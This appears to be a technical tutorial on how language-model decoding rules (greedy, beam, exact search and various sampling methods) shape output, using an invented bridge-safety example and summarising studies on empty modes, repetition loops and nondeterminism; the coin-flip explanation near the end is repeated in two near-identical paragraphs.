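# How decoding strategies can change what a language model's output expresses

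## From next-word probabilities to a finished text

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Decoding is the procedure that turns those estimates into a finished text. The simplest decoding rule takes the most probable word at each step. Others pick words at random according to their probabilities, keep several half-written texts going in parallel, or write many complete texts and then keep one. The same model can give different answers to the same question under different rules. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the meaning does too. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that the choice of decoder may matter more than the model's architecture.

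### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and counts a word as roughly 1.25 tokens.

The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, explains the calculation. The network condenses the preceding text into a vector, which is a row of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, set during training. A token's logit is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) plus a constant for that token. The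 logit is higher when the two vectors line up better.

Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to one. The softmax function makes probabilities out of them. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Hydari and Iqbal's toy case is a customer-support assistant with four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials come to about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, the total is about 19.13, and the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave those probabilities exactly as they are. And softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, however absurd the token would be at that point.

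These probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, form the next-token distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) warns against reading the distribution as a set of beliefs, because a probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token follows such a text, and a false statement can be a very common continuation.

### The probability of a whole text

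The probability of a complete text follows by multiplication. The chain rule of probability gives

p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end, is the string probability of the text, or its likelihood. One of the factors is the probability of stopping, because a special end-of-text token closes every text.

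Since no factor exceeds 1 and most fall well below it, the product shrinks quickly. Suppose every token in a text had a probability of 0.45. Ten such tokens would have a string probability of about 0.00034, or one in 2,900, and a thousand would have one of about 10⁻³⁴⁷. The usual number format on a computer gives out near 10⁻³²⁴, so the machine would record the longer text as having probability zero and could no longer compare it with another of the same kind. Software avoids this by working with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

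log p(y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The thousand-token text then has a log probability of about −799 (all figures here use natural logarithms), which is easy to store. The ranking of texts stays the same, because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. Log probabilities are never positive, and the closer to zero, the more probable the text. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that multiplying probabilities tends to make a string's probability fall exponentially with length, so a long text will usually have a lower probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

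Scoring an existing text takes little computation, since twenty tokens need only twenty next-token distributions. Finding the highest-scoring text is much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but each has a probability, and no computer could list them all and pick the most probable.

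Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that a decoder with access only to a model's next-token probabilities needs, in the worst case, a running time that grows exponentially with the length of the text to guarantee finding the best one. Their worst case is a model that rates every token as equally probable at every step. No beginning looks more promising than any other, so the decoder can't safely skip any branch. Real models' probabilities are far less uniform. The theorem therefore rules out a fast decoder that is guaranteed to find the best text for every model, but leaves open how well a fast search works on a particular one.

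### An invented example: the bridge

The following example and its probabilities are invented. Someone asks a language model, "Is the bridge safe to cross?" The first token of the reply is "No" with probability 0.45, "Yes" with probability 0.40, or "Not" with probability 0.15. The rest of the reply counts as a single token, and there are seven possible replies in total.

| Reply | First token | Continuation, given the first token | String probability | Log probability | Verdict |
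|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, it isn't | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.15 | −1.90 | unsafe |
| No, stay off | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.15 | −1.90 | unsafe |
| No, it's cracked | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.15 | −1.90 | unsafe |
| Yes, it is | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −1.02 | safe |
| Yes, for now | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −3.22 | safe |
| Not safe | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | −2.59 | unsafe |
| Not really | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | −2.59 | unsafe |

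The mode of the distribution is the complete text with the highest string probability, which here is "Yes, it is", at 0.36. Because the mode depends on the probability of the whole text, it need not begin with the most probable first token, which here is "No". The mode also need not be likely, and in this example a random draw has a 0.64 chance of giving some other reply.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its own logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

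H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. The first token of the bridge reply has an entropy of 1.01. After "Yes", entropy drops to 0.33, because "it is" follows nine times in ten. After "No", it is 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes. Entropy is easier to picture when converted to the number of equally probable options that would leave the same uncertainty, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. That number is about 2.7 for the first token, 1.4 after "Yes" and 3 after "No".

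### Picking a text or drawing one

The meaning of "decoding" varies a little. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) at one point defines it as the search for a text that maximises some score, but also applies "decoding algorithms" to methods that choose at random. The broader sense is more useful here and covers two families of rules.

One family of decoding methods searches for the text that is best by some standard. The most common standard is the probability of the whole string, and searching for the most probable string, or mode, is called MAP ("maximum a posteriori") decoding. Greedy search and beam search approximate this. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a different standard and looks for the text that agrees best with the model's other likely outputs.

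The other family of strategies draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. This works like dividing a line one unit long into pieces, one for each token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. In the bridge example, "No" covers 0 to 0.45, "Yes" covers 0.45 to 0.85, and "Not" covers the rest. The decoder generates a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62, which falls in the piece for "Yes". It appends "Yes" to the text, asks the model for the next distribution, and divides a new line. This time "it is" covers 0 to 0.90, so a second random number of 0.31 completes the reply "Yes, it is".

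The decoder is the only source of randomness in this procedure. With the same weights, input and numerical conditions, the model computes the same probabilities every time. The decoder's random numbers also come from a deterministic formula with a starting value, called the seed, so a run can be repeated exactly. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that describing a language model as inherently random is imprecise, since the same model can run with either a deterministic or a random decoding rule. They add that a commercial service's output can still vary between runs for other reasons, such as which other requests its machines are processing at the time.

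Whether a deterministic rule or random sampling is better depends on what the text is for. Trauger and Tewari compare two aims, under the generous assumption that the model's probabilities are exactly right. If the aim is to match one correct answer, the optimal rule is deterministic, because random sampling does worse whenever it has some chance of drawing a worse text. If the aim is to produce new texts in the proportions in which they really occur, a rule that returns the same text every time gets an infinite loss, the worst possible score, while plain random sampling matches those proportions exactly.

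Plain sampling draws each token from the model's next-token distribution without changing that distribution. Welleck and colleagues call this ancestral sampling, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call it pure sampling. Although it chooses only one token at a time, by the chain rule it produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it. On the bridge question, the chance of drawing "Yes" and then "it is" is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, which is the string probability of that reply. Over a thousand runs, "Yes, it is" should turn up about 360 times and "Yes, for now" about 40.

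All other ways of drawing one token after another change the distribution first. Temperature sharpens or flattens it, and truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Greedy search is an extreme case that gives the top token all the probability. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes decoding in general as two steps, first constructing a new distribution from the model's scores and then either sampling from it or taking its most probable token. If the first step changes the distribution, the output no longer follows the model's own probabilities. There can be good reasons to make such a change, but Aboulalaâ observes that someone who wants to know what the model's distribution contains should sample from it unaltered.

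### One distribution, several answers

The seven bridge replies give two verdicts, and the person at the bridge cares only about the verdict. The replies that mean "unsafe" have a total probability of 0.60, and those that mean "safe" have 0.40. The most probable single reply still means "safe", because nearly all of the 0.40 belongs to one wording, while the 0.60 is split among five. Different wordings of the same meaning are called surface forms, and string probability ranks surface forms rather than meanings.

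Kuhn and colleagues used the same kind of sum to measure a model's uncertainty. In their example, a model asked about the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. It falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are merged into one meaning with probability 0.9, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the idea to detect some of the answers that models make up. Merging strengthens the leading answer in the Paris example, but in the bridge example it changes which answer is most probable. The new lead is small, since the entropy over the two verdicts is 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a fair coin.

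The result also depends on how coarsely we group the replies. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same only if each implies the other. By that test, "No, it's cracked" and "No, it isn't" are different, since a bridge can be unsafe without a crack. The test would group "No, it isn't" with "Not safe" and perhaps with "Not really", for a total of 0.30 at most, and "Yes, it is" would still be the most probable answer. The figure of 0.60 comes from grouping replies only by whether they tell somebody to cross or to keep off. That grouping is sensible for a person about to step onto the bridge, but somebody has to choose it, because the probabilities don't determine how to group the replies.

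A decoder that finds the most probable complete reply will answer "Yes, it is". One that commits to the most probable first token will begin with "No". Unaltered sampling will return an "unsafe" reply in about six runs out of ten and a "safe" one in the rest. Each decoder is working correctly, but the person asking sees only one reply and not the probabilities behind it. Because the replies differ even though the distribution is the same, it is unclear which should count as the model's answer. Saying that the model "intended" a reply could mean that it was the most probable text, that it carried the most probable meaning, that it fairly represented the whole distribution, or that it matched an answer already determined inside the network before the first token appeared.

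## Greedy search and beam search

At each step, greedy search takes the most probable token from the model's next-token distribution and appends it to the text. It stops when that token is the end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit, and it never changes earlier tokens.

On the bridge question, greedy search picks "No" first because it has a probability of 0.45, against 0.40 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "Not". The three continuations of "No" tie at one in three, so the decoder needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is "it isn't", the reply is "No, it isn't", and the whole string has a probability of 0.15. A reply beginning with "Yes" was more than twice as probable, but greedy search misses it because it never computes what would follow a token it didn't choose.

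### Keeping several beginnings

Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidate texts at once. That number is the beam width, k. A common version works like this:

1. For each unfinished text in the beam, compute the next-token distribution.
2. Extend the text with every token in the vocabulary, adding the token's log probability to the text's running total.
3. Pool the extended texts with any texts that have already ended, and keep the k with the highest totals.
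4. If the best of these has ended, return it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy search. With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it compares up to 160,000 extended texts at each step and keeps five.

With a width of 2, beam search on the bridge question works as follows. After the first step, the totals are −0.80 for "No", −0.92 for "Yes" and −1.90 for "Not", so the search drops "Not". The second step produces five complete replies. "Yes, it is" has the highest total at −1.02, the three "No" replies tie at −1.90, and "Yes, for now" is last at −3.22. The decoder returns "Yes, it is", which is the mode.

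Beam search changes the advice from keeping off the bridge to crossing it, and its answer is the better one by string probability. Greedy search chose the verdict with the larger total probability, 0.60, but only by luck. If one of the three "No" replies had begun with "Never" instead, the probability of starting with "No" would have fallen to 0.30, and greedy search would have started with "Yes" too.

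Beam search can also miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first-token probabilities were 0.35 for "No", 0.33 for "Not" and 0.32 for "Yes", with the continuations as before. "Yes, it is" would still be the most probable, at 0.288, but a beam of width 2 would discard "Yes" at the first step.

### Exact search and the empty translation

A search error occurs when a decoder looking for the mode returns a less probable text. Counting search errors requires knowing the true mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a decoder guaranteed to find it and ran it on neural machine translation systems, which assign probabilities to possible translations token by token, given the source sentence.

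Stahlberg and Byrne's method relies on the fact that an unfinished text can only become less probable as it grows. Once it is less probable than a complete text already found, the decoder can drop it and all its continuations. Stahlberg and Byrne ran an ordinary beam search first and used the probability of its result as the initial threshold. Their decoder then searched depth-first. It extended one beginning until the text ended or fell below the threshold, then backed up and tried the next token. Any complete text above the threshold set a new one. At each point the decoder tried the end-of-text token first, because finding a complete text early often raised the threshold and reduced the remaining search.

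In the bridge example, greedy search's reply has a probability of 0.15, which serves as the initial threshold. "No" has a probability of 0.45, so the decoder explores its continuations, but finds no reply above 0.15. "Yes" leads to "Yes, it is", which raises the threshold to 0.36. "Not" has a probability of only 0.15, below the threshold, so the decoder discards it without computing either of its continuations. The method is guaranteed to find the most probable reply, but not within any particular running time, so it doesn't conflict with Trauger and Tewari's theorem on worst cases.

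Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German with a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the output's words and short runs of words also occur in a human translation, and takes points off if the output is too short. Researchers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. A correct translation can lose points if its wording differs from the human version.

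| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Beam search translated well even though it missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. Exact search always found it, but translation quality collapsed. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end-of-text token. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so each of these sentences counts as a search error, and together they make up about nine-tenths of the errors at width 10. In these cases the model was wrong to give its highest probability to a useless text, and the search errors kept that text out of the output.

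The mode was empty most often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. Other network designs had the same problem, with empty modes for 47.7% of sentences in a recurrent network, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger, highly tuned Transformer. These systems all date from 2018 and 2019. The Transformer's lower figure suggests that a better model reduces the problem without removing it.

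Training also affects how often the mode, the most probable output, is empty. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the mode was empty for 64.7% of sentences with a standard English-German Transformer. The figure fell to 34.9% when they left out label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. It fell to 0.9% when they added machine-made translations of the training sentences to the data. They warn against judging a model by its mode alone, since two models can both rank the empty text first even though one ranks good translations next and the other ranks bad ones next.

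Newer language models can have empty modes too. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on three 7-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 human-written instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, a base model trained only to predict text. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions with full responses. The non-empty modes were often good, but some failed in other ways. Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder for "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction itself. These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages don't show how often a current assistant's mode is empty.

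### The bias towards short texts

An empty translation has an advantage because its probability has only one factor, the probability of the end-of-text token. Suppose a good translation takes 20 tokens, including the end-of-text token, and each has a probability of 0.7, so the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at the very start, the empty translation is more probable. Sampling would produce it about once in a thousand runs, which may be tolerable, but exact search would return it every time. Yoshida and colleagues found that in a Chinese-English system, the probability of an empty translation declines as the source sentence gets longer, but too slowly to offset the growing number of factors in a real translation.

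Ruling out the empty text doesn't remove the bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were only slightly longer than that. Fixing the output to the length of the human translation worked better. On a subset covering 48.3% of the sentences, exact search with this constraint scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. The most probable text of the right length was a good translation, but in practice the right length isn't known in advance.

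The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens:

score(y) = log p(y) / |y|

where |y| is the length of text y. In the 20-token example, the good translation scores −0.36 and the empty one −6.9, so the good one wins easily. The bridge replies all have two tokens, so normalisation would leave their ranking alone.

On the same subset of sentences, length normalisation raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU but lowered beam search of width 10 from 37.0 to 36.3. Even with normalisation, exact search did no better than beam search without it. Stahlberg and Byrne also object that dividing by length has no justification in probability theory, and that methods of this kind often work only at the beam width they were tuned for. Yoshida and colleagues point out that normalisation also doesn't prevent a system from copying the source sentence instead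 of translating it, because the copy is about the right length.

### Why wider beams can do worse

The length bias explains why beam search can produce worse translations as the beam gets wider. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step. A beam of width 5 or 10 will usually drop it in favor of the first words of real translations, but a beam of width 100 may keep it. The empty text's probability then stays fixed, while the probability of every unfinished candidate falls with each new token. After enough steps the empty text can become the most probable candidate, and the search stops. A wide beam favors other texts that end too early in the same way.

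In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, wider beams made fewer search errors but scored lower on BLEU because their translations were too short. A beam of width 100 still made search errors on 53.6% of sentences and ran ten times slower than one of width 10. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such translation systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

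Besides shortening outputs, a wide beam can favor wrong reasoning. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied beam search over chains of reasoning, where a scorer rates the competing paths. Any scorer makes some random errors. The more paths it rates, the more likely it is that a wrong one gets a high score by luck, and the search keeps the paths with the highest scores. In their analysis, the greatest useful beam width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths and σ is the size of the scorer's errors. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. When they scored paths by perplexity, which reflects the average log probability per token, the greatest useful width was 1, meaning that no beam they tried helped. With the same search, a process reward model, which is a separate model trained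 to grade reasoning steps, supported a much wider beam, so the difference came from the scoring method.

### Translation and stories

Beam search became known for its good results in translation, but it did badly at stories. Wiher and colleagues compared decoders across five tasks. In German-to-English translation, beam search of width 10 scored 41.2 BLEU, compared with 40.1 for greedy search and 17.4 for unaltered sampling. Human raters preferred beam search's summaries of news articles even to the human-written reference summaries.

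In story writing the order reversed, and raters usually ranked the best story from any of the deterministic decoders (greedy search, beam search and a variant of beam search) below the worst one from the random decoders. Between 88% and 99% of the deterministic decoders' stories ended in a phrase repeated over and over, compared with less than 0.3% of those from unaltered sampling. The story model was GPT-2, from 2019, and a current post-trained model may produce such repetition far less often.

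Beam search works better for translation than for story generation because a source sentence determines most of a translation's content. Good translations therefore resemble one another, and a probable text is often a good one. A story prompt allows countless good stories, each so improbable that a dull or repetitive text can easily be more probable than any of them. Even in translation, good results depend on an incomplete search, since beam search with a width of 5 or 10 stops well short of the mode, the model's most probable output.

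The effect of decoding on length also depends on the task. In Wiher and colleagues' experiments, nearly every decoder produced translations close to the human length. For stories, beam search averaged 248 to 287 tokens and greedy search averaged 922, so searching for probable text doesn't always produce short text. *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey, recommends beam search for tasks where the output length is fairly predictable, such as translation and summarising, and less so for dialogue or stories.

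### Where beam search is still in use

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, states that sampling has become more common than beam search for generating open-ended text with large language models. It also states that a beam width of 2 to 5 is usually sufficient for beam search.

Machine translation still relies on beam search. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe a width of 5 as common practice. They tried widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, going from English into 124 languages. About half of the languages gained from width 7, which suggests that a single setting for all languages is a poor compromise. Their quality measure counts overlapping runs of characters and words, so, like BLEU, it undervalues good paraphrases. They also tested Tower+,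 a large language model trained further for translation, and found that a wider beam raised the probability of the output most for languages the model doesn't officially support.

Beam search can also find a set of likely texts rather than a single best one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a beam of width 20 to look for the near-copies of a memorised passage that a model is likely to produce. It uses them to estimate how readily the model would reproduce text from its training data, such as *Winnie the Pooh*.

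### Why greedy output can change between runs

Greedy search uses no random numbers, but commercial services often return different outputs for the same prompt at temperature 0, the setting that selects it. The fullest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches. When a batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how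 busy the server is, so other people's requests can very slightly change a user's logits, even though the same batch would give the same numbers every time.

Such a shift changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens are almost equally probable. But once one token changes, the model computes every later distribution from a different text. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job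 that normally took 26.

Later measurements suggest that these changes seldom affect short, checkable answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated greedy runs of four models on 6,596 versions of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes switched between right and wrong, about equally in both directions. Longer tasks give near-ties more chances to occur. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. Runs of one model typically diverged at token 56 even at temperature 0, compared with token 5 at temperature 1. Changing the software has a larger effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, swapped only the component that computes attention, one of the network's main operations, and the text changed for 39% to 55% of the prompts.

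On the bridge question, rounding couldn't overturn the lead of "No" (0.45) over "Yes" (0.40), so greedy search would begin with "No" on every run. Rounding could decide which of the three tied "No" replies appears, which would change the wording but not the verdict. If "No" and "Yes" were almost equally likely, the verdict could depend on how busy the server was. Some reasoning models don't offer greedy search because they don't accept a temperature of 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, had to run these models at their default temperature.

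## The likelihood trap and repetitive text

Beam search looks for probable stories, but people rate its stories below those from random sampling. A story's probability may be unrelated to its quality, or it may be a good guide to quality only up to some point. To find out, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked people to rate texts from across the whole range of probabilities (*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, 2020).

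### Ratings from nonsense to repetition

The model was GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a web article, and each continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so no text could gain probability by stopping early. A pool of 146 online raters judged 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

Average ratings rose with log probability up to −58.09 and fell at higher values, a pattern Zhang and colleagues named the likelihood trap. One of their prompts was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, and broke off in the middle of a sentence about the quarterback. A reasonable continuation, which described him as keeping the team afloat and then discussed a defender's form the year before, had a log probability of −74. Another continuation described the team as in the race for its division and then repeated the prompt's opening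 sentence word for word. Its log probability was −14, making it about 10²⁶ times as probable as the reasonable one. Very improbable texts were bad in a different way. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a string of garbled names had a log probability of −229, compared with −86 for a sensible continuation and −23 for a repetitive one.

The turning point is a rough estimate because each point on the study's graph averages only five texts and raters often disagreed. Their agreement in paired comparisons was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure of −58.09 applies only to texts of 30 tokens, which is −1.94 per token.

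Random sampling rarely reaches the trap. In the experiments, less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, but for some prompts nearly half of the samples did. Discarding those samples left only worse ones, so a log probability that indicates repetitive text after one prompt can be normal after another.

Zhang and colleagues built a decoder around their finding. It drew whole continuations at random, discarded any with a log probability above −58.09, and favored the more probable of the rest. Raters liked its output less than that of any standard sampling method at similar diversity. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the fixed cutoff contributed to this result, and that string probability also misses something that token-by-token methods capture. They paired texts of equal string probability, one drawn by unaltered sampling and the other at a temperature of 0.7,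 which favors probable tokens at every step. Raters clearly preferred the texts drawn at 0.7.

A single very odd word can spoil a sentence, yet a text that contains one can be about as probable as a text that doesn't. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have almost the same joint probability as nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.0025.

### Comparing decoders at equal diversity

Most decoders can produce better-rated text if their settings make them more cautious. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything. Each reply is acceptable, but the conversation is terrible. They therefore judged decoders on quality and diversity together:

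G = Q + λH

Q is the average human rating, H is the entropy of the decoder's distribution over whole texts, and λ is how much variety matters for the task. λ would be near zero for translation and larger for dialogue.

The study compared its own decoder with temperature sampling, top-k sampling (which draws from the k most probable tokens) and nucleus sampling (which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total), all three of which are common. Each decoder was tested at five settings, and each setting produced ten texts for each of 48 prompts. Raters made over 38,000 paired comparisons of nearly 10,000 texts.

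Quality varied strongly with entropy for every decoder. Unaltered sampling produced the most diverse texts and the worst ones. Nucleus, top-k and temperature sampling were about equally good at high diversity, but at low diversity nucleus sampling was better than top-k, and top-k was better than temperature. If a study tests each decoder at only one setting, a method can therefore appear better just because its setting produces less diverse text.

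Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of unaltered samples to the training objective. Training penalises a model heavily for giving real text a very low probability, but much less for giving some probability to bad text. The model therefore learns to assign some probability to nearly everything that people write, and also to a lot of text that they wouldn't write.

### Human text is less predictable than decoded text

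Holtzman and colleagues used the term degeneration for output that turns bland, incoherent or repetitive because of how it was decoded. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several decoders, using the same size of GPT-2. Each passage continued the opening of a web page that the model had not seen in training, and ran for up to 200 tokens. They then compared the passages with what people had written, using perplexity:

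perplexity(y) = exp(−log p(y) / n)

where n is the number of tokens. If every token in a text had a probability of one in twelve, its perplexity would be 12. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
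| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unaltered sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A passage counted as looping if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times in a row. Beam search scores better than greedy search on this measure, but largely because wider beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for repetition.

The continuations from Zhang and colleagues fit the same pattern. Converted to perplexity, the reasonable football text scores 11.8, close to the human average, and the repetitive one scores 1.6, close to greedy search. The turning point is at 6.9. The match is only approximate because the two studies differ in prompts and lengths.

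Human writers mostly use predictable words, but now and then they choose a very unlikely one. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Truncation Blind Spot* by using five open models to rank every possible token by probability at each point in human-written texts. Depending on the model, the median rank of the writer's token was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155. A decoder that always takes the top token never makes these unlikely choices.

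Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of human language itself. People tend not to state the obvious, so text whose every word is as predictable as possible contains little information for the reader. If they are right, larger models trained in the same way won't close the gap, because the training objective rewards predicting each word but doesn't separately reward being informative.

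### How a loop sustains itself

In one example, the prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 produced a plausible sentence about a scientific study, named a Mexican university as its source, and then repeated the university's name until the end. With a width of 64 or more, the model produced no text.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, and even for phrases sampled at random instead of taken from human text.

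The bridge example shows how this affects different decoders. Suppose the reply "No, stay off" can continue with another "stay off" or with one of six equally likely reasons. Let the probability of another "stay off" be 0.4 at first, 0.7 after one repetition and 0.9 after two or more. Greedy search repeats "stay off" forever, because it is always the most probable continuation. Unaltered sampling repeats it three times in a row with a probability of only 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.25. Even after many repetitions, it has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the loop at each step.

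The feedback comes partly from induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes induction heads as performing a form of pattern completion. If the current token is "stay", an induction head finds an earlier "stay" in the text and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This helps a model reuse an unusual name or follow a pattern from examples in its prompt, but once a phrase has been repeated a few times, it also makes the model more likely to repeat the phrase again.

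Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found signs of a second process behind repetition. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had small Pythia models continue them with greedy search. In 82% of cases, the continuation repeated itself. They then produced the same loops by putting the repeating sequence in the prompt twice. Although the output was identical, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start in the natural loops, while in the prompted ones the probability began much lower and rose steeply.

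The attention heads also behaved differently in natural and prompted loops. Two heads contributed to both, but in natural loops they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies of the sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts the natural loop and the copying mechanism then contributes. In natural loops, most heads pushed slightly towards repetition and none pushed strongly against it, while in prompted loops a few heads pushed against it.

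These measurements show which tokens each head favors, but they don't prove that the head causes the loop. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that in one small model, Gemma-2B, the neurons most active during repetition were concentrated in some of the same layers as the induction heads. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a later causal analysis found that such neurons often act downstream of induction heads and amplify their copying signal.

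### Would a perfect model have the same problem?

Feedback explains why a loop is hard to leave, but not why the most probable text is so often bad. One explanation doesn't require any fault in the model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

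If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips, called the mode, is all heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 0.08. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, so the mode is very different from the sequences the coin usually produces. Information theorists call those usual sequences typical. A typical sequence has a log probability close to minus the entropy of the whole process, which here is −67.3, while the mode has a log probability of −51.1.

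The two verdicts on the bridge have the same odds as this coin, 0.60 for "unsafe" and 0.40 for "safe". If a hundred people asked and each received an unaltered sample, the most probable list of verdicts would be "unsafe" a hundred times, but an actual list would usually contain around forty "safe" verdicts.

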